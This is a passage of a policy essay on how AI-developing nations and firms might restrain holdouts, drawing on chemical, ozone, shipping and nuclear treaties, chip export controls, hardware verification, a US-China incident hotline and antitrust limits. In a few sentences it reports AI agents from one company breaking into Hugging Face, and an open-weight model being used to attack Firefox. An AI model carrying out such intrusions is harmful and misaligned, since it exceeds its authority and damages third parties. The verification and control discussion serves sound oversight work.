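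Amodei says an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. But he says the lead over China is usually 6–12 months at most, and accepts that democracies can't safely slow down by more than their lead. To gain that much time, they would need a longer lead, followers that slow down with them, or an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

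The blogger Scott Alexander's 2025 essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose the Race With China* argues that safety rules cost too little to decide the race. It estimates that the rules then under discussion, such as testing and reporting, would add on the order of 1% to the cost of training a leading model. America's advantage in computing power was many times larger. In more recent figures from Epoch, Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Even if every American developer bore a 20% overhead like the one Constantin reports for OpenAI's monitoring, the ratio would be about six to one.

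Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries, so their disadvantage may be smaller than this suggests. Alexander's argument also applies to rules that cost money, but extra chips can't fully make up for the time lost when a rule makes a developer wait. Someone can accept his argument and still want a pause for other reasons.

The table gives the premise on which each pair of views differs.

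| Pair of views | What they disagree about |
|---|---|
| Restraint is futile / only a worldwide ban is safe | Whether the winner could control what it had built |
| Restraint is futile / leaders can use their lead | Whether a leader can spend part of its lead and stay ahead |
| Restraint is futile / safety rules are cheap | How much safety rules slow a developer down |
| Only a worldwide ban is safe / leaders can use their lead | Whether a year or two of extra work could make powerful AI safe |
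| Only a worldwide ban is safe / safety rules are cheap | Whether testing and reporting can prevent the worst outcome |
| Leaders can use their lead / safety rules are cheap | Whether safety now requires lost time as well as money |

The claims about how far a slowdown would set a developer back are the easiest to check. On present evidence, the futility argument is weak against small measures, because a delay of a few days can't erase a three-month lead over the nearest open-weight rival. The argument is much stronger against a pause of a year or two, which is longer than any lead that Raschka, Epoch or Amodei reports.

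Lifland and Amodei largely agree about who is ahead and by roughly how much, but they differ by years over how long it would take to make AI safe. Measuring the gap more accurately would therefore not settle the disagreement about control. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to tell when the safety work is finished.

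## What can members do to make a holdout matter less?

Members control access to many things a holdout may want, such as customers, ports, insurance and computer chips. They can also check one another more closely, talk to the holdout, or prepare for the harm it may do. The table lists the main remedies as they would apply to AI.

| Remedy | Holdouts it can reach | Holdouts it misses | Main cost |
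|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on selling in members' markets | Companies, including those of allies and rivals, that want customers there | Developers that sell only elsewhere; anonymous users of open-weight models | Members may lose useful products |
| Pressure within the industry | Companies that would suffer from a competitor's accident | Rival powers; anonymous users | Fees, inspections and shared secrets |
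| Limits on advanced chips | Companies, allies and, in part, rival powers | Anyone who needs only a few chips | Lost sales and worse relations |
| Verification | Companies and governments that accept inspection | Those that refuse it; anonymous users | Money and some loss of secrecy |
| Hotlines and talks | Rival powers | Anonymous users | Very little |
| National law | Companies at home | Most foreign developers; anonymous users | Compliance costs, which weigh most on small firms |
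| Better defences | All of them, by limiting the damage they can do | Dangers that no defence can stop | Large and continuing expense |

### Refusing to trade with outsiders

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists. The first covers chemical weapons and their closest ingredients, which have almost no peaceful use. Members may not trade these with countries outside the treaty. Since April 2000, they have also been barred from trading chemicals on the second list with those countries. This list includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas. The third list covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics. Members may sell these to a country outside the treaty if the buyer's government certifies that the use is peaceful.

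The limits probably helped to bring in the United States. In 1997 the American chemical industry warned that staying out could cost it up to $600 million a year in exports, and the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. But the United States was easy to persuade because it had already decided to destroy its stockpile. Israel has still not ratified despite its large chemical industry, and North Korea trades too little for the limits to have much effect.

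The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had stronger trade rules. Members had to stop importing these chemicals from outsiders in 1990 and stop exporting the chemicals to outsiders in 1993. They also agreed to stop importing outsiders' refrigerators and other goods that contained the chemicals. An outsider could avoid the restrictions without joining if it showed that it kept to the same limits as members.

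South Korea, which had been expanding its own production, joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, and studies often credit the threat to Korean exports. China and India also wanted money. Rich countries offered developing ones $160 million over three years to help them switch to other chemicals, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined, which both did. By 2009 every member of the United Nations belonged to the protocol. Nobody can separate the effect of the threat from that of the payments, and substitutes for the banned chemicals soon became available, which made joining cheaper.

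The threat was also easy to believe because carrying it out helped members' manufacturers by keeping out cheaper goods from countries without limits. Governments often drop sanctions that hurt their own businesses, as the United States did with India and Pakistan after their 1998 nuclear tests. The rules also discouraged manufacturers from moving factories to non-member countries, because those factories could no longer sell to members.

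An equivalent for AI would be to refuse services from developers that lack agreed safeguards. Mengesha instead suggests rewarding companies that have good emergency plans with government contracts, public computing power or lighter regulation. Either approach would matter to a company that sells AI services but would do little about a free open-weight model, because there is no sale to block and anyone can copy the file across a border.

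### Inspecting whoever comes into port

A shipowner can register a ship in a country that has few safety rules or doesn't enforce them. To counter this, the main shipping conventions require members to give ships from non-member states "no more favourable treatment" than their own. An inspector in Rotterdam can therefore check a ship against rules that its home country never accepted, and hold it in port until the owner fixes any serious faults.

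In 1978 the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities agreed to coordinate their inspections and share the results, so that a ship with a bad record would face more checks in any of their ports. The group has since grown to include Canada. In 2023 it carried out about 17,000 inspections and detained about 4% of the ships.

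Port inspection works without the holdout's consent, but only on ships that need the port. Many of the old tankers that carry Russian oil to Asia avoid European ports but can still spill oil on European coasts as they pass.

The EU's AI Act similarly binds companies that offer models in Europe whether or not they signed the code of practice, so Meta has the same legal obligations as Google. The strictest duties also apply to open-weight models if they are powerful enough. The Act presumes that a model is powerful enough if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

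A company can respond to a market's rules by keeping its products out of that market. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation, but people elsewhere could still use them. The EU's AI Act may also miss a model that its developer uses only internally, even if that model is speeding up the development of more dangerous ones. A regulator that orders a company to withdraw an open-weight model can't retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

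Europe also relies on the threat of lawsuits. From 9 December 2026, its strict liability rules will treat standalone software as a product, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), so a person harmed by a defective program will not have to prove that its maker was careless. David Sacks prefers product liability to government approval of new models. Liability applies even to companies that have signed no safety commitments, but they pay only after the harm. It is a weak deterrent against a disaster that would cost far more than the company is worth.

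### Why every nuclear operator joined the same club

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. The accident hurt every company with a nuclear plant, because the public grew more afraid of reactors and the regulator ordered expensive changes at all of them. Before the end of the year, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its members' plants. Every American nuclear operator joined the institute, which the political scientist Joseph Rees describes in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*.

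The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant about every two years. Many of the inspectors are engineers on loan from other operators. The institute grades the plants and keeps the grades from the public, but the heads of the companies learn one another's grades, which embarrasses those at the bottom.

Operators face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. They insure one another through a mutual company that requires INPO membership and considers the institute's grades when it sets premiums. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, federal law requires all the operators to help pay, and they can owe more than $150 million for each reactor they own.

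Even so, INPO needed the government regulator's backing. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning letter about the company's managers, and the company's two top executives soon left.

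Reactors became more reliable, with unplanned automatic shutdowns falling from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The regulator tightened its rules over the same period, so the improvement can't all be credited to INPO.

AI developers share some of this stake. An attack by one company's agents helped persuade the heads of four companies to call for a slowdown, and a worse incident could bring strict regulation for all of them. But American power companies mostly had their own territories and could often recover the cost of safety from their customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, so one company's accident may increase another's sales. They also have no duty to pay for one another's disasters. Chinese developers also have less to fear from angry American voters.

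Governments could give frontier developers a stronger shared stake in preventing major accidents, for example by requiring all of them to contribute to compensation after one. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary scheme instead. An intermediary would arrange deals in which developers share computing power or data, and would charge a fee to fund safety research. Developers that dealt with each other directly to avoid the fee would lose access to the intermediary's later deals.

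Suppose, using invented figures, that each deal is worth 20 to a developer and that its share of the fee is 5. A developer that cheats saves 5 once but loses 15 in every later round because it is excluded from future deals. Cheating is worthwhile only if the developer values the next round at less than a quarter of the present one. Kapelko argues that a small group of developers can expect many future deals with one another, which makes exclusion a serious threat. But a developer that thinks it is about to win the race may not care about future deals.

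The scheme could also backfire, because sharing resources speeds up AI development. Kapelko shows that the scheme helps only if the research it funds improves safety without adding much to models' capabilities, but a lot of safety research improves both.

### Controlling the chips

The most advanced AI chips come mainly from American designers and a Taiwanese manufacturer, which depends on machines that only one Dutch company makes. That gives a few allied governments control over something every frontier developer needs. The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since October 2022.

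Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay in favour of stricter controls, estimates that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It cites a study that found the US would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if the US tightened its controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from such controls, but executives at Chinese AI companies have also named the chip shortage as a main constraint.

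Enforcement of export controls is incomplete. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had smuggled or tried to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The policy has also wavered. That same month President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers. In May 2026 Anthropic still complained of loopholes, and in September Amodei again called for export controls, along with a crackdown on distillation and tighter security at American developers.

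Anthropic thinks stricter enforcement could secure a lead of 12–24 months, about as long as the extra year or two Amodei wants for safety work. The lead would make people safer only if American developers used it to slow down, and they might prefer to keep it.

The chip controls also lack a feature of the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, which a non-member could end by meeting the same standards as members. The United States has named no safety standard that Chinese developers could meet in return for chips. The controls may therefore weaken China without giving it a reason to be careful.

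LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* distinguishes two policies in Amodei's September essay. One is to throttle Chinese development, and the other is to seek a deal to ban certain dangerous uses of AI, test models before release and limit how fast AI can improve itself. The article's subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, suggests combining them by easing the restrictions on China in exchange for a slowdown. That would give China something to gain, but any chips it received would be hard to take back if the deal failed.

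Chip controls are least effective against people who download open-weight models. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, but running one takes far fewer, and an attacker can rent them.

### Making it harder to cheat first

A government may stay out of an agreement because it expects others to cheat. Verification can help with this kind of holdout by detecting cheating sooner.

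Inspections can deter secret cheating if they find it early enough. In the earlier model of ten identical actors, each gets 50 a year if all cooperate fully. One that secretly drops back to minimal effort gets 90.5 while the other nine carry on, a gain of 40.5. If they discover the cheating and all ten give up, each gets 9.5, a loss of 40.5. An actor therefore gains from cheating only if it stays hidden for more than half of the period that the actor cares about. Over ten years, inspectors have five years to find it. In a race that one developer can win for good, a cheat needs to stay hidden only until it wins, so inspectors must find the cheating much sooner.

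*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes building verification into AI chips. A small extra processor in a tamper-resistant case on each chip could prove what the chip had been doing. Countries that don't trust one another could each supply a processor, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. The extra processor would add to the cost, perhaps raising the overhead from 5% to 10%.

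Inspectors would also watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one chip in a thousand, the chance of finding at least one bad chip would depend on how many there were:

| Compromised chips | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

This would work well against a secret training run, which needs many chips. It would be nearly useless against someone stealing a finished model, since a single compromised chip might be enough for that, according to Aarne and Petrie. A country could also hoard ordinary chips, so they would add a register of factories, chips and data centres, and expect intelligence agencies to look for anything missing from it.

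These measures can't reach a holdout that refuses inspection, although a good register would make its chips easier to count. Even members that trust one another's reports may disagree about how much danger is too much. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which cooperation collapsed when players didn't know the threshold for catastrophe, even though they understood the stakes.

### A hotline to Beijing

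Talking to a holdout can keep an accident from becoming a conflict, even though it doesn't restrain the holdout. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, the Chinese government might take it for a deliberate attack.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) says they reached the agreement during President Xi's state visit to Washington and planned the next round of talks for November. They also agreed to speed up work on communication in a military crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

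It was a small step. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis*. A channel for incidents will need a shared definition of an incident, and the two governments didn't even use the same name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the American announcement, which refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese one, which simply refers to AI.

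The model for an AI channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. The two governments used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to explain what their navies were doing. But a hotline works only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. An AI channel would have a further limit, because a government can report only what its developers have noticed and told it.

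### What a draft treaty would do to outsiders

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that would limit the computing power used to train an AI model, track advanced chips and stop some kinds of research.

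The draft would give outsiders reasons to join, but it doesn't depend on every country joining. Members would keep AI chips and the equipment for making them away from countries outside the agreement. With credible evidence that any country was working towards superintelligence, members could act to stop that country, even if it had never joined. They would start with sanctions, and could use sabotage or military force if nothing else worked.

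International law makes it hard for members to force a holdout to comply, because a treaty can't impose duties on a state that hasn't accepted it. The United Nations Charter also forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, which any of five countries can veto. Attacking a nuclear-armed holdout would risk the kind of catastrophe the agreement is supposed to prevent.

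That risk could be worth taking only if Yudkowsky is right that nobody could control a superintelligent system. The draft also relies on both the United States and China being members. A coalition can deny chips to a small country, but nobody could enforce the agreement against either of them.

### Turning promises into law

A government can solve the problem of domestic holdouts by making the rules compulsory. Amodei's November essay sets out five principles for American legislation:

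- Developers must assess the risks of their models.
- They must have the models tested and audited.
- They must admit outside evaluators who work inside the company.
- Speed limits must prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.
- Developers must pace the development of the most capable models.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block dangerous training or releases, arguing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that his rivals published similar appeals within hours. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and wanted developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a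 global agreement that humans must always control AI.

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. He argued that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while companies that make many small, specialised models can't. The arithmetic supports him, since a $10 million audit adds 1% to the cost of a $1 billion model but doubles the cost of a $10 million one.

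A law could protect small firms by applying only to the most capable models, as Amodei's plan for frontier legislation would. But it would then miss smaller models that become dangerous when someone downloads and alters them, a risk safety advocates have long stressed.

Compulsory rules can also be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American research group, reviewed a framework that would require a government agency to test new models before release. The agency could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests missed a deadline, so the requirement's strength would depend on the agency's staffing. The institute adds that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still had not settled which attacks were serious enough to report.

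An American law would bind Meta as firmly as Anthropic, but it would have little power over a Chinese developer with no American business. No such law is in force so far. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen could find no new law.

### When an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Without a law, companies would have to agree among themselves, and antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to. A joint promise to delay better products looks a lot like a cartel. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

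Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that customers would get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their main evidence is that the companies' leaders publicly supported Amodei on the same day. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

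Public statements of support are not in themselves an agreement, so the suit may fail. But it would be hard to defend against on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public.

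AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies seeking both regulation and exemptions were sincere (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Sacks told the companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", but he also opposed the waiver that would let them make that agreement without legal risk.

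For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts about agreements to slow AI. Most opposed a special exemption, partly because industries have often used safety as a cover for restricting competition, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. For example, companies can ask the Justice Department to say in advance whether it would challenge a plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

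Sharing test methods or warnings about attacks is probably safe under existing law. A joint pause is legally much riskier, and so is a promise by several companies to stop dealing with a holdout. That rules out some of the stronger penalties. A law ordering every developer to pause would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

### Preparing for a model nobody can recall

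None of these remedies works against an anonymous person who has already downloaded a dangerous model. Members can only make the model less useful to that person, for example by screening DNA orders or fixing software flaws before an attacker finds them.

A lead over holdouts helps members fix security flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, and says Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws that month than in all of 2025. But a fix protects people only once they install it, as attacks on Firefox by the open-weight model GLM-5.3 showed. Members therefore need to distribute fixes quickly as well as develop them.

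Mengesha argues that AI companies' policies focus on preventing failures and neglect what to do afterwards. He points to public health, where international rules require governments to report a possible emergency within a fixed time. Companies, cloud providers and governments could likewise work out beforehand who would warn whom and who would shut down what. Such plans protect people whether the failure comes from a holdout or a member, and they don't require the holdout's agreement.
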